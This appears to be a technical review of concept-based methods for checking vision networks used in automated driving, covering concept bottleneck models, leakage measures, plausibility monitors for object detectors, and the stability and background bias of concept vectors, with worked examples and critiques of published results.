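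The set of vectors again came from recorded ranges. Mangal and colleagues first used all images that the network assigned to a class, then only the correctly classified ones, and finally smaller groups with similar patterns of neuron activity. For each set, they calculated how badly a vector in it could break the rule. The violations became smaller as the sets became narrower. Three of the 21 small groups for trucks and cars had no violations, but each contained only a single valid point, so proving the rule there shows no more than testing that point would.

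The researchers conclude that proofs are possible for large models, but that the properties hold only in small regions. They often attribute the violations to vectors in the sets that do not correspond to realistic images. The mathematics is simpler than in a proof from pixels, but realistic inputs are still hard to describe.

### What the alignment assumes

A proof about z concerns CLIP's representation of "wheels", applied to ResNet18's vector after it has been mapped into CLIP's space. If the map were perfect, z would equal CLIP's own vector for every image. Mangal and colleagues call this faithful alignment and acknowledge that their map does not achieve it. On test images, the map explained about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's vectors.

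They argue that the match need not be perfect as long as the translated concepts behave sensibly, which they checked on test images. Most of the expected comparisons held for trucks, except those involving "text". This supports the interpretation on average, but the proof covers every vector in a set, including many that no test image produced.

An example from the 2024 paper shows how hard it is to interpret a mismatch. ResNet18 classified a photograph of a ship as a frog. CLIP classified the photograph itself correctly, but classified the vector translated from ResNet18 as a frog. The paper presents this as evidence that the two models' representation spaces do not align perfectly. Another possible explanation is that the translation is accurate and ResNet18 itself represents the ship as something like a frog.

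Much the same group adopts the second interpretation in a follow-up, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025). They use the same classifier and dataset but replace proofs with statistics. They split the network into an encoder, which produces the vector w, and a head, which turns w into a class. They attribute a mistake to the encoder if CLIP classifies the photograph correctly but gives a different answer for the translated vector, and to the head if both of CLIP's answers are correct.

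ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, of which CLIP classified 145 correctly. The method attributed 61 of these mistakes to the encoder and 84 to the head. To test it, the researchers damaged parts of the network on purpose:

| Damaged part | Errors attributed to the encoder | Errors attributed to the head |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons throughout the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block within the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

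The method usually found the right part of the network in the first two tests. In the third, it attributed most errors to the head, although the damage was in the encoder. An engineer relying on it might retrain the wrong part.

Hu and colleagues also tested the concept comparisons as a monitor for misclassified images. Over all classes, it caught 16.3 per cent of the mistakes and left 95.1 per cent of the correct images unflagged. They used a quarter of the images for this test, or about 41 mistakes and 1,200 correct classifications, so the monitor would catch about 7 mistakes and raise about 59 false alarms. The published detection rates for individual classes are between 50 and 100 per cent, which cannot average to 16.3 per cent, however many images each class has.

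The reliance on CLIP would be a particular problem on the road. The version in this study classified only 14.8 per cent of images correctly after changes in brightness, which a vehicle encounters at every tunnel. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, looks for small sets of concepts that determine a classifier's answer. It still uses CLIP to define the concepts, and it was also tested on image classifiers, not driving detectors.

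## Networks built to output named concepts before they decide

The checks described so far start from a finished network and search its layers for concepts that nobody trained it to represent. An engineer can also choose the concepts first and train a network to output them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for deep networks. Their models have two parts. The first, g, turns an image x into one value for each named concept, and the second, f, turns these values into a decision:

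ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

Here ĉ stands for the predicted concepts and ŷ for the predicted class. The second part receives only the concept values, not the image, so these values form the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues build such a model from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, then training each unit to match a human label.

Suppose a model sorts road users by three concepts, with these made-up scores for the classes:

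pedestrian = 2 · leg − 2 · wheel − windscreen

cyclist = leg + 2 · wheel − windscreen

car = −leg + wheel + 2 · windscreen

In one image, a hedge hides most of a bicycle, and the model misses the wheel.

| | Leg | Wheel | Windscreen | Pedestrian score | Cyclist score | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Wheel corrected to 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

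Correcting the wheel concept changes the answer from "pedestrian" to "cyclist". Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. They tested it on a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, where correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Nobody in a moving vehicle could make such corrections, so for driving, intervention is mainly a method of testing. Intervening is harder when the concept model is added after training. Koh and colleagues point out that even if a combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the network's activations so that only that concept changes.

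### The joint training loss

An engineer can train the two parts independently, so that f learns from the true concept labels, or in sequence, so that f learns from the concepts that g predicts. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

L = L_class + λ · (L_1 + … + L_k),

where L_class measures the error in the decision, L_1 to L_k measure the errors in the k concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

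In the cyclist example with cross-entropy, the missed wheel has a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.3 and the other two concepts about 0.1 each, for a total of 2.5. The class scores give "cyclist" a probability of 0.35, so the class loss is 1.05. The concepts make up about 70 per cent of the total loss with λ = 1, but only about 2 per cent with λ = 0.01. At the lower value, training does little to make the "wheel" unit represent wheels. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the X-ray model, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly worse.

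### A second opinion on a detector's boxes

In *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) used a concept bottleneck model to monitor object detectors. The monitor cuts each detected box out of the camera image and classifies the crop. It raises an alarm if the detector reported a person but the monitor does not classify the crop as one.

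The bottleneck's ten concepts are all parts. Five indicate a person (head, arm, torso, leg and hand) and five indicate a car (wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate). Keser and colleagues trained the monitor jointly on Broden, the collection of labelled images from *Network Dissection*. On Broden test images, it recognised each part with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

Camera images from a vehicle differ from Broden photographs, and labelling parts for every new camera would be expensive. Keser and colleagues therefore added a first layer that turns the crop into an edge image largely unaffected by lighting and colour. To test it, they applied nine kinds of distortion, including fog, snow and blur, to the Broden test images. Without the layer, accuracy for persons fell from 89 per cent to between 33 and 35 per cent under every distortion. With it, accuracy was 87 per cent on clean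 images and between 65 and 86 per cent on distorted ones. They did not put an ordinary classifier through the same test, so the results show the benefit of the edge layer but not of the concepts.

They then tried the monitor on two detectors, at first without further training. For YOLOv5 on MS COCO, they looked for hallucinated objects, meaning boxes that don't overlap any annotated object of the same class. The monitor found 12 per cent of the hallucinated cars but only 4 per cent of about 3,000 hallucinated people, and about four in five of its alarms for people were false. Its true performance may be better, because the researchers inspected more than 50 of the missed hallucinations and found that most were due to missing or inaccurate annotations.

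The second detector was SqueezeDet, trained on KITTI, a dataset of German street scenes. Here a box counted as a false positive if it overlapped the annotated object too little, for example because it was shifted or too small.

| Class | Training of the monitor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Broden only | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Car | Fine-tuned on SqueezeDet's boxes | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Pedestrian | Broden only | 0.83 | 0.01 |
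| Pedestrian | Fine-tuned on SqueezeDet's boxes | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Fine-tuning made the monitor far more sensitive, but Keser and colleagues do not report what share of SqueezeDet's boxes were false positives. If 70 per cent of the pedestrian boxes were wrong, a monitor that flagged every box would have a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1, almost the same as the fine-tuned monitor's scores.

The monitor does not read the detector's layers, so its concept values cannot show what the detector represents. If a detector recognised pedestrians by the pavement under their feet, the monitor would still find arms and legs in the crop and confirm the detection. However, an engineer can use the same monitor with a different detector.

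When a detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no bounding box, so there is no crop to check. Keser (2023) notes this limitation in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* and proposes building the concept layer into the detector as the next stage of the research.

### When a concept value carries more than the concept

A list of visible parts is not enough to tell whether a box is in the right place, because a pedestrian's legs may be missing from the list if the box cuts them off or if a parked car hides them. The fine-tuned monitor still found 95 per cent of the false positives among pedestrian boxes. Keser and colleagues describe labels for wrong boxes in the fine-tuning data but no labels for parts, and they do not report how well the units recognised parts after fine-tuning. The units may therefore have learned to encode something other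 than the ten parts.

The main objection to bottleneck models is that a concept value can carry more information than whether the concept is present. This problem, usually called leakage, arises because the value can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model has to tell pedestrians from cyclists, and every image shows a leg. The "leg" unit gives 0.95 for pedestrians and 0.85 for cyclists. With a cut-off at 0.5, the unit is always right about the leg, but the classifier f can also identify the class by testing whether the value is above 0.9. If an engineer then sets "leg" to its true value of 1, the model classifies every cyclist as a pedestrian.

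*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it predict "male".

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than the true concept does:

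CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)) / H(y)).

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. H(y) is the entropy of the class, the total uncertainty about it, and I is the mutual information, the part of this uncertainty that disappears once the concept is known. In the leg example, the true concept is the same in every image and gives no information about the class, while the predicted value determines the class completely, so CTL has its maximum value of 1. The researchers average the score over all concepts. A second score, interconcept leakage, measures how much more information the predicted concepts give about one another than the true ones do.

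Accuracy does not reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both were 100 per cent accurate on the concepts and the task. The researchers then fed the true concepts to each model's second part and compared it with a classifier trained on true concepts. The model with λ = 0.1 was just as accurate as this classifier, but the model with λ = 0.01 was 67 percentage points worse. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so CTL is a useful but imprecise warning.

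*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies the same scores to four types of bottleneck model, with one training run each. The average CTL was 0.05 for ordinary bottleneck models and 0.10 for concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. An energy-based model scored almost 0, but only because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore not evidence that a decision depends on the concepts. Leakage estimates also vary with the method. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their own measure depended on the type of classifier used to calculate it. They tested the measure mainly on synthetic data.

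*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) used heatmap-style explanation methods and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

### Reducing leakage

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before the decision prevents the concepts from carrying extra information, provided the first part of the network is also trained without regard to the decision. Rounding usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Increasing λ also reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage levelled off above zero, and that with λ above about 10 the models often learned the task poorly or leaked more again.

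Leakage is more likely when the concepts do not contain enough information for the task. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. They recommend first training a classifier on the true concept labels alone. If even a flexible classifier does badly, the concepts are incomplete, and without further labels the task is not suited to a bottleneck. Leakage is also more likely when the second part of the network, f, is too simple. It rose in seven of nine comparisons when f was linear but the class depended nonlinearly on the concepts.

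*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) limits which concepts can influence one another and the decision, and reports less leakage as a result. Other designs allow leakage to improve accuracy. When researchers removed up to 90 per cent of the concepts from an embedding model for bird species, its accuracy hardly changed, so most of the named concepts cannot have been necessary for its decisions. Some models have a bypass that carries image information around the bottleneck. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), closing it can make these models much less accurate.

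### A traffic-sign model with stated safety requirements

In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) chose rounding to avoid leakage. The group, which includes researchers from the Fraunhofer institute IKS, built a bottleneck model for a system that recognises motorway construction zones. The system hands control back to the driver when it sees a roadwork sign, so the dangerous error is missing a sign.

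The model sorts cropped photographs from a German benchmark into 43 classes of traffic sign. It uses 43 concepts in five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. A roadwork sign, for example, is white and triangular with a red border and a construction-site symbol. The researchers first trained the part that predicts concepts, rounded its outputs at 0.5, and then trained a small network to predict the class from the rounded values.

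Researchers compared the bottleneck model with an ordinary network of the same design as its concept part, training each 50 times from different starting values. On the 12,630 test images, the ordinary network averaged 99.06 per cent accuracy, or about 119 errors, and the bottleneck model averaged 97.34 per cent, or about 336 errors. The bottleneck model's recognition rate for roadwork signs was also about two percentage points lower on average, although the best bottleneck model missed only one of these signs.

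The concepts let the researchers write more detailed requirements. The requirement "Roadwork signs shall be detected" normally becomes a minimum recall and precision for the class. With the bottleneck, they added a minimum recall on roadwork signs for each of the four concepts, so that an assessor can check whether the model recognises the sign's colour, border, shape and symbol. They then connected these requirements to Burton and Herd's safety argument for machine learning, a tree of claims whose top claim is that the system meets its safety requirements in its defined context.

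| Supporting claim | What the bottleneck adds |
|---|---|
| The specification is adequate | A description of every sign class in terms of concepts |
| The design is suitable | A readable middle layer and rules that limit the effect of errors |
| Tests show the required performance | Separate requirements for individual concepts |
| The system detects and handles faults in use | Rules that flag implausible combinations of concepts |

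The researchers' summary has no entry for another claim in the tree, that the training and test data are sufficient. However, they expect concept labels to help analyse how well the data cover the possible signs.

The study shows where evidence about concepts would fit in a safety argument, but it supplies little of that evidence. The researchers do not set values for the minimum recalls or report the recall of the four roadwork concepts. They illustrate the rules with an example but do not measure how many errors the rules catch.

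The rules require exactly one main colour and one shape, and allow at most one border colour, three numbers and three symbols. In the published example, the model recognised none of a priority sign's concepts and classified it as "no entry", which breaks two rules because the model found no colour and no shape. The rules would not have caught the best model's error on the one roadwork sign it missed. The model recognised the sign's colour, border and shape but not its symbol, and classified it as a yield sign, and the rules allow a white triangle with a red border and no symbol.

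The same sign shows a problem with how the researchers measure severity, which is by counting the wrong concepts (the Hamming distance). The missed roadwork sign has a distance of only 1, although it is the error the system most needs to avoid. An ice warning sign that the model mistook for "keep right" has a distance of 7. The measure helps find images the model failed to read, but it does not rank errors by danger.

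### Does the sign model reason from its concepts?

Costa de Araujo and colleagues tested whether the concepts and the classes agreed. They counted an image as correct on concepts only if all 43 were right.

| | All concepts correct | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Class correct | 12,288 | 57 |
| Class wrong | 0 | 285 |

The design makes the zero easy to achieve. Every class has its own combination of concepts, so the second part only has to learn which class each of the 43 combinations belongs to. The 57 images are more informative. In one, the model predicted a red border that was not there and still gave the right class. The second part may still work when the concepts contain small errors, or it may have learned which errors tend to occur with which sign.

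Rounding also does not prevent a model from recognising the sign as a whole and then outputting the concepts that go with it. The researchers assigned concepts to classes, not to individual photographs, so every roadwork sign has the same four labels, even if dirt covers the symbol. The model's "red border" unit might respond partly to the construction-site symbol, because every training image with that symbol is also labelled with a red border. The researchers name such correlations between concepts as a threat to their results. They did not test altered signs, such as a roadwork symbol inside a blue border, which would help show how much the unit responds to the border and how much to the symbol.

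### Costs compared with adding concept models afterwards

Training a bottleneck requires concept labels for the training images. Traffic signs take little labeling work, since a single table of 43 classes and 43 concepts, with 1,849 entries, covers the whole dataset. Pedestrians differ in pose, clothing and visibility, so someone would have to label each image separately. Costa de Araujo and colleagues also expect their approach to be harder to apply to pedestrians because the concepts are harder to define. An engineer who adds a concept model to a trained network needs labels only for the concept being modeled, on a sample of images.

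The loss of accuracy varies with the task. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, an ordinary network misclassified 17.5 per cent of bird photographs, compared with 19.9 per cent for the joint bottleneck and 24.0 per cent for the independent one. For knee X-rays, the joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, and the sequential one matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. The joint bottleneck was also more accurate on birds when the researchers swapped the backgrounds that had accompanied each species in training, with an error of 48 per cent compared with the ordinary network's 63 per cent.

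Bottleneck models also recognised the concepts more accurately. For birds, they got about 3 per cent of the concepts wrong, compared with 9 per cent for linear concept models on the ordinary network. This is a reason to train a network on concepts from the start, but it gives no information about a detector already in use. For that detector, the linear concept model's poorer result may be the relevant finding, because the network may not represent the concept clearly.

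Changing the list of concepts also takes a lot of work. Yield signs point downwards and roadwork signs point upwards, so a concept "points downwards" would give the sign model a second way to tell them apart. To add it, the engineers would have to add labels for the new concept, retrain both parts of the model and repeat the tests. A concept model added after training would also need the labels, but the engineers would not have to retrain the network.

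## How far the concept models themselves can be trusted

A badly fitted concept model can make a check of the rule "cars have wheels" fail even if the network represents wheels clearly. It can also hide a real defect, for example if a "leg" model detects no legs on the pedestrians that the detector misses.

### Different vectors from the same layer

Training a concept model starts from random weights and uses a limited number of examples, so two runs on the same layer can produce different vectors. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, measured this on three detectors (YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD) and three classifiers (ResNet50, SqueezeNet and EfficientNet). The concepts were legs, head and torso for the detectors, and stripes, zigzags and dots for the classifiers. The researchers trained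 each concept model 15 times under different starting conditions, with 80 example images per concept, and tested it on 20 more.

Their stability score is a product:

stability = mean F1 × mean pairwise cosine similarity.

F1 measures how well a model separates its concept from the other two. The cosine similarity is the average over all 105 pairs of the 15 vectors. With a mean F1 of 0.8 and a mean cosine of 0.5, stability is 0.4.

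The product does not show which factor is low. One set of vectors for ResNet50 had a cosine of 0.976 but an F1 of only 0.423, so training reliably found almost the same poor vector. If the test set contained the same number of images of each concept, a model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.5.

The number of weights in the vector made the largest difference. Averaging each filter's map over all positions reduces the original TCAV vector to one weight per filter, and averaging over the filters leaves one weight per position. The table gives the best score across the tested layers.

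| Network | One weight per filter | One weight per position | One weight per filter and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.915 | 0.399 | 0.626 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.882 | 0.548 | 0.647 |
| SSD | 0.909 | 0.567 | 0.712 |
| ResNet50 | 0.900 | 0.581 | 0.689 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.876 | 0.474 | 0.752 |
| EfficientNet | 0.885 | 0.513 | 0.816 |

For a layer with 256 filters and a 20 by 20 grid, the full concept vector has 102,400 weights, while the version with one weight per filter has only 256. Many different sets of 102,400 weights can separate a few hundred examples, and which one training finds depends partly on the starting conditions. Vectors with one weight per position separated the concepts worst, which supports the view that combinations of filters carry information about a concept. The study did not test Net2Vec, which also uses one weight per filter.

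Stability also depended on the layer. With one weight per filter, it rose in YOLOv5 from 0.732 in the first tested layer to 0.915 in the sixth, then fell somewhat. More examples helped up to a point, but 80 per concept were usually only slightly better than 40 or 60. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 in one part of the paper and at least 60 in their conclusion. They also asked whether network size matters, and found similar best scores in all six networks. But the networks differ in architecture as well as size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

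The random images used to train TCAV's concept vectors add further variation. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the variance of these vectors falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Going from 50 to 200 random images therefore cuts the variance to about a quarter and the typical deviation to about half.

The stability scores for the detectors come from easier images than those a vehicle's camera would capture. Mikriukov and colleagues took patches of legs, heads and torsos from large pictures of people and pasted them onto random noise. The "leg" model had to distinguish legs from heads and torsos, but not from lamp posts or table legs. Mikriukov and colleagues advise engineers to run the stability test on their own concepts before any safety-critical use.

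### Unstable gradients

A second source of instability in TCAV's sensitivity score is the gradient of the class score, which can change sharply with tiny changes to the image. Mikriukov and colleagues compared the ordinary gradient with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for 50 noisy copies of the image, on ResNet50 and YOLOv5.

The instability was greatest in shallow layers. In the first tested layer of ResNet50, with full-size vectors, smoothing reversed the sign of 146 out of 1,500 sensitivities. The average change was 31 per cent of the average sensitivity. In the last tested layer, no sign changed and the average change was 0.7 per cent. For YOLOv5, the signs agreed in at least 91 per cent of cases in every layer.

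Mikriukov and colleagues call the effect on TCAV "minimal", which is fair for a score over many images because reversals in opposite directions largely cancel out. In the first ResNet50 layer, 733 sensitivities were positive before smoothing and 747 afterwards. But without smoothing, an engineer who wants to know whether "leg" contributed to one detection would get the wrong sign in about one case in ten, if the smoothed value is correct. Smoothing takes more than 50 times as much computation. Checks that use only concept masks, like the limb rule, avoid the problem because they need no gradients.

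### Learning the background

A concept model can be perfectly repeatable and still depend on the wrong thing. Suppose a layer has one filter that responds to round shapes and another that responds to asphalt at or just below a grid position. A "wheel" model multiplies their responses by 1 and 0.5 respectively, adds a bias of −0.9, and marks the position as "wheel" if the sum is above 0.

| Position | Round shape | Asphalt | Sum | Marked as wheel |
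|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel on a road | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Empty road | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | No |
| Round window | 0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | No |
| Wheel on grass | 0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | No |

If the training photographs contain only the first three cases, the concept model makes no mistakes on them but misses the wheel of a car that has come off the road. The layer may have a third filter that responds to tyres and would have found both wheels, in which case the network did not cause the error.

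Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, looked for this kind of dependence in whole objects, but not in wheels or other parts. They cut out objects from photographs, covering 20 classes from Pascal VOC and 50 from a subset of ImageNet, and pasted them onto scenes from Places205, a collection of labelled places. To avoid scenes that already contained the object, they discarded any scene where it was among a classifier's top five predictions.

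They then scored concept models trained on ordinary photographs and averaged the results over seven networks. The table shows how much the IoU of the Net2Vec models differed from their IoU on a mixture of all backgrounds.

| Concept | Road | Field | Indoors | Machinery | Original photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −6.8% | +10.9% | −17.8% | −27.5% | −6.2% |
| Bicycle | +0.3% | +10.9% | −10.1% | −35.0% | −12.3% |
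| Person | −2.3% | +1.1% | −1.7% | −6.9% | −6.3% |
| Street sign | −9.7% | +9.5% | −12.9% | −19.7% | −6.1% |
| Cow | +0.2% | +8.8% | −19.1% | −17.9% | +14.7% |
| Cat | +2.1% | −1.9% | +8.4% | −0.3% | +10.6% |

These changes are relative, so a car model with an IoU of 0.50 on mixed backgrounds would have about 0.47 on roads and 0.36 among machinery.

The results for cows and cats fit the wheel example, since the models did better in each animal's usual surroundings, but the models for cars and street signs did worse on roads, where these objects belong. Schwalbe and colleagues say that undetected objects in the pasted scenes cannot fully explain this. Scenes of machinery lowered the score for nearly every concept, possibly because of their rich texture, so some of the differences may reflect how cluttered a scene is rather than learned associations with the object.

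The paper's main warning is that concept models find wild animals less well on roads, but the published changes in score are small. The score fell by 0.9 per cent for red foxes and rose by 0.7 per cent for wild boars. Each figure comes from only 10 test photographs of the animal, pasted onto several scenes, and the paper gives no error ranges. The evidence that backgrounds affect concept models is much stronger than the evidence that roads make wild animals harder for them to find.

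Schwalbe and colleagues trained new concept models on objects with random backgrounds to find out where the bias came from. The new models did better on changed backgrounds and lost little or no performance on the original photographs, even with only one random background per image. The models for cows, dogs, motorbikes and people improved most, so their bias probably came from the example photographs. If a model still does badly on roads after such training, the problem may lie in the network's own representation. The researchers did not test whether the remaining weaknesses cause the networks to make errors.

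Testing a concept model for a part, such as a wheel, requires more care, because pasting a whole car onto a meadow removes the road but leaves the bodywork around the wheel. A "wheel" model that had learned to detect the dark area under a car door would pass this test.

### One vector for a varied concept

The local concept embeddings of Mikriukov and colleagues, the per-image vectors that separated near cars from distant ones, show how much a single concept can vary. For a photograph of a cat on a sofa, the optimiser fits the filter weights to reproduce the cat's outline as closely as possible in that photograph alone. A second photograph, with a dog beside the cat, gives a different vector because the weights must also exclude the dog. The researchers made 3,212 such vectors from MS COCO.

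If the vectors for one concept fall into several groups, the network may represent the concept as several sub-concepts. Vectors for distant cars formed their own group only in the two detectors, not in the four classifiers. The researchers suggest that classifiers lose distant cars because they are trained on photographs in which one object fills much of the frame, and because their deeper layers have coarse grids. Vectors for people formed groups by activity, such as tennis or skiing.

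Groups can also contain several concepts. Mikriukov and colleagues measure this with purity, the share of vectors in a group that belong to its most common concept. A group of six car vectors, three truck vectors and one bus vector has a purity of 0.6. On MS COCO, the highest average purity in the tested layers was 0.48 for the detector DETR, 0.43 for YOLOv5 and 0.61 for SWIN, a transformer classifier.

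Cars, trucks and buses overlapped in every network. In the mixed groups, the researchers found that annotators had sometimes labelled the same vehicle as both a car and a truck, and that "truck" covers vans, pickups and articulated lorries. A "truck" model may therefore get a low score for marking a van that an annotator called a car, even if the network represents the van sensibly. The researchers found further labelling errors among the vectors farthest from the rest of their concept, including an animal whose contour the annotator had drawn without filling in the inside.

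It is less clear how much accuracy is lost by using a single vector. For each image, Mikriukov and colleagues applied the average vector of the best-matching group. The resulting masks were about as good as those of Net2Vec or slightly better, although choosing the best match gives the groups an advantage. The average of all local vectors did worse than Net2Vec. In the background study, however, the same kind of average did slightly better than Net2Vec, with a mean IoU of 0.48 in late layers compared with 0.45. The two studies used different training losses, which may explain why they ranked the methods differently. Both differences are small compared with the variation between concepts and networks.

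Local vectors also shift when the image is noisy. In the last tested layer of YOLOv5, the similarity between vectors from clean and noisy images was 0.97 with 1 per cent noise and 0.58 with 10 per cent. The researchers describe the vectors as robust, but a similarity of 0.58 corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees. Cameras produce more noise in the dark, so a concept model fitted to daylight images may work less well at night.

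### Entangled concepts and the choice of examples

A vector can also represent two concepts at once. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call a concept's vector entangled with a second concept if images that show the second concept always have a larger dot product with the vector than images that do not.

Traffic signs make this likely because stop signs are both octagonal and red, so the examples for "octagonal" will nearly all be red. Suppose one filter responds to octagons and another to red, and the "octagonal" vector is (0.8, 0.6). A red triangle activates only the second filter and gets 0.6, while a blue circle gets 0. With a cut-off at 0.5, the concept model classifies the triangle as octagonal. Under the rule "red and octagonal → stop sign", a network that correctly detects no stop sign then appears wrong.

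Nicolson and colleagues built an artificial dataset called Elements to study such effects. Each image contains simple objects whose colour, shape, texture and position the researchers control, so they know how the concepts relate to the classes. They also applied their tests to a skin cancer classifier, where entangled concepts made the TCAV results impossible to interpret. They recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts to check whether they are as similar as expected.

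They also found that a vector can depend on position. If all the examples of stripes are on the left of the image, the vector may represent "stripes on the left". In countries that drive on the right, the nearest pavement is on the right of the camera image, so a vector with weights for each position could learn "pedestrian on the right".

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) proposes turning correlated vectors closer to right angles with each other after training. This could help separate "octagonal" from "red", but it would defeat the purpose of the similarity test for arms and legs.

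Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of negative examples, the images that do not show the concept, can also substantially change what a concept vector represents. If an engineer compares photographs of legs on pavements with random indoor photographs, the vector may partly represent "outdoors". Street scenes without people would be better negative examples.

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports that the choice of example dataset "profoundly influences" the explanations, and concludes that the explanations apply only to images like those in the dataset. Schwalbe's thesis used MS COCO photographs to fit body-part models for detectors trained on driving scenes, so this mismatch may partly explain the models' low scores. The 2022 paper also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. If ankles are harder to recognise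 than people, an "ankle" model will often be wrong when the detector is right.

### What labels for parts cost

Fitting a concept model takes relatively few labels. With 60 examples each, five body parts need 300 outlines, which take five hours to draw if each takes a minute. Testing needs far more labels. Scoring the five models separately at three distances and on ten types of background, with 50 images for each combination, would require 7,500 outlines, or 125 hours of work. Pasting the same cut-out people onto all ten backgrounds would reduce the number of outlines to 750.

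Several methods can replace some of the drawing, but each introduces its own errors. A program can draw the masks from keypoints, but the outlines are crude and the labels overlap, as in the size study. This also requires a dataset in which people have already marked the joints.

A simulator can produce exact masks because it records which part of which object each pixel shows. It can also render rare scenes, such as a child between parked cars. However, a concept model fitted to rendered legs may learn the look of the rendering software, so a low score on camera images does not show that the network fails to represent real legs. Image generators can supply varied backgrounds, as they did for some training images in the background study, but they sometimes add unrequested, unlabelled objects.

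In concept mining, a program finds patterns that recur in a layer's activations and cuts out the parts of the images that cause them, and a person then names each pattern. In the stability study, Mikriukov and colleagues inspected 30 patterns from three layers of YOLOv5 and kept three, which they named "legs", "head" and "torso". This replaced hundreds of hand-drawn outlines. But the mined examples show only what the network already responds to. If it doesn't respond to the legs of people in wheelchairs, mining will not supply examples of them, and the "leg" model will seem better than it is.

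Vision-language models need only a written description of the concept. CLIP, the model behind the rules about trucks and wheels, compares a description with a whole image, so it does not locate a leg or a wheel. Its mistakes, which were common after changes in brightness, can also look like mistakes by the network being checked. It is safer to use such a model to find candidate images, in which a person then confirms and outlines the concept.

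### Small objects and the choice of layer

Low resolution can remove a small concept from the labels before training begins. When fitting local concept embeddings, Mikriukov and colleagues resize the outlines and activation maps to a common grid to save computation. In an image 640 pixels wide, a leg 10 pixels wide covers 1.6 cells of a 100 by 100 grid but only 0.8 cells of a 50 by 50 grid, so it may vanish from the label and leave the concept model with nothing to learn.

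With a 50 by 50 grid, 52 per cent of the local vectors in one layer of YOLOv5 had an IoU of 0. The share fell to 22 per cent with a 100 by 100 grid and to 6.5 per cent with a 200 by 200 grid. The detector was the same each time, so the 50 by 50 result alone would have greatly understated what it represents.

The layer also contributes to these failures, because it has the coarsest grid in YOLOv5 and mainly helps detect very large objects. With the 100 by 100 grid, its mean IoU was 0.55, compared with 0.69 for a later layer that combines several resolutions. A tester who looked only at the coarse layer might conclude that YOLOv5 does not represent small objects, although it does so elsewhere.

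Choosing a layer requires checking purity as well as mask quality. In DETR, the mean IoU of the local vectors fell only from 0.70 in the second layer of the encoder to 0.66 in the last, but purity fell from 0.48 to 0.22. The last layer still separated objects from their backgrounds but hardly distinguished one kind of object from another. A "truck" model from this layer could outline vehicles well and still confuse trucks with buses.

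Purity was highest in the last tested layer for classifiers, but in an intermediate layer for both detectors. According to *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, researchers commonly use a network's second-to-last layer, but this may not suit detectors. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers because vectors for the same concept affect the output differently in different layers.

An engineer who tries ten layers should use one set of images to choose the best layer and another to measure the score to report. Otherwise, the reported score will be partly due to luck. If a concept model finds distant legs in the sixth layer but not in the tenth, the detector may have lost that information in between.

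### Controls for a check

Training a concept model several times shows whether a result depends on the starting conditions. If the limb rule raises an alarm beside a parked van, the engineer can repeat the check with 15 separately trained "leg" models. If only 3 of them raise the alarm, the original alarm probably came from how that one model was fitted. If 14 do, the starting conditions are not the cause, but all 15 models may share a bias from the photographs they were trained on.

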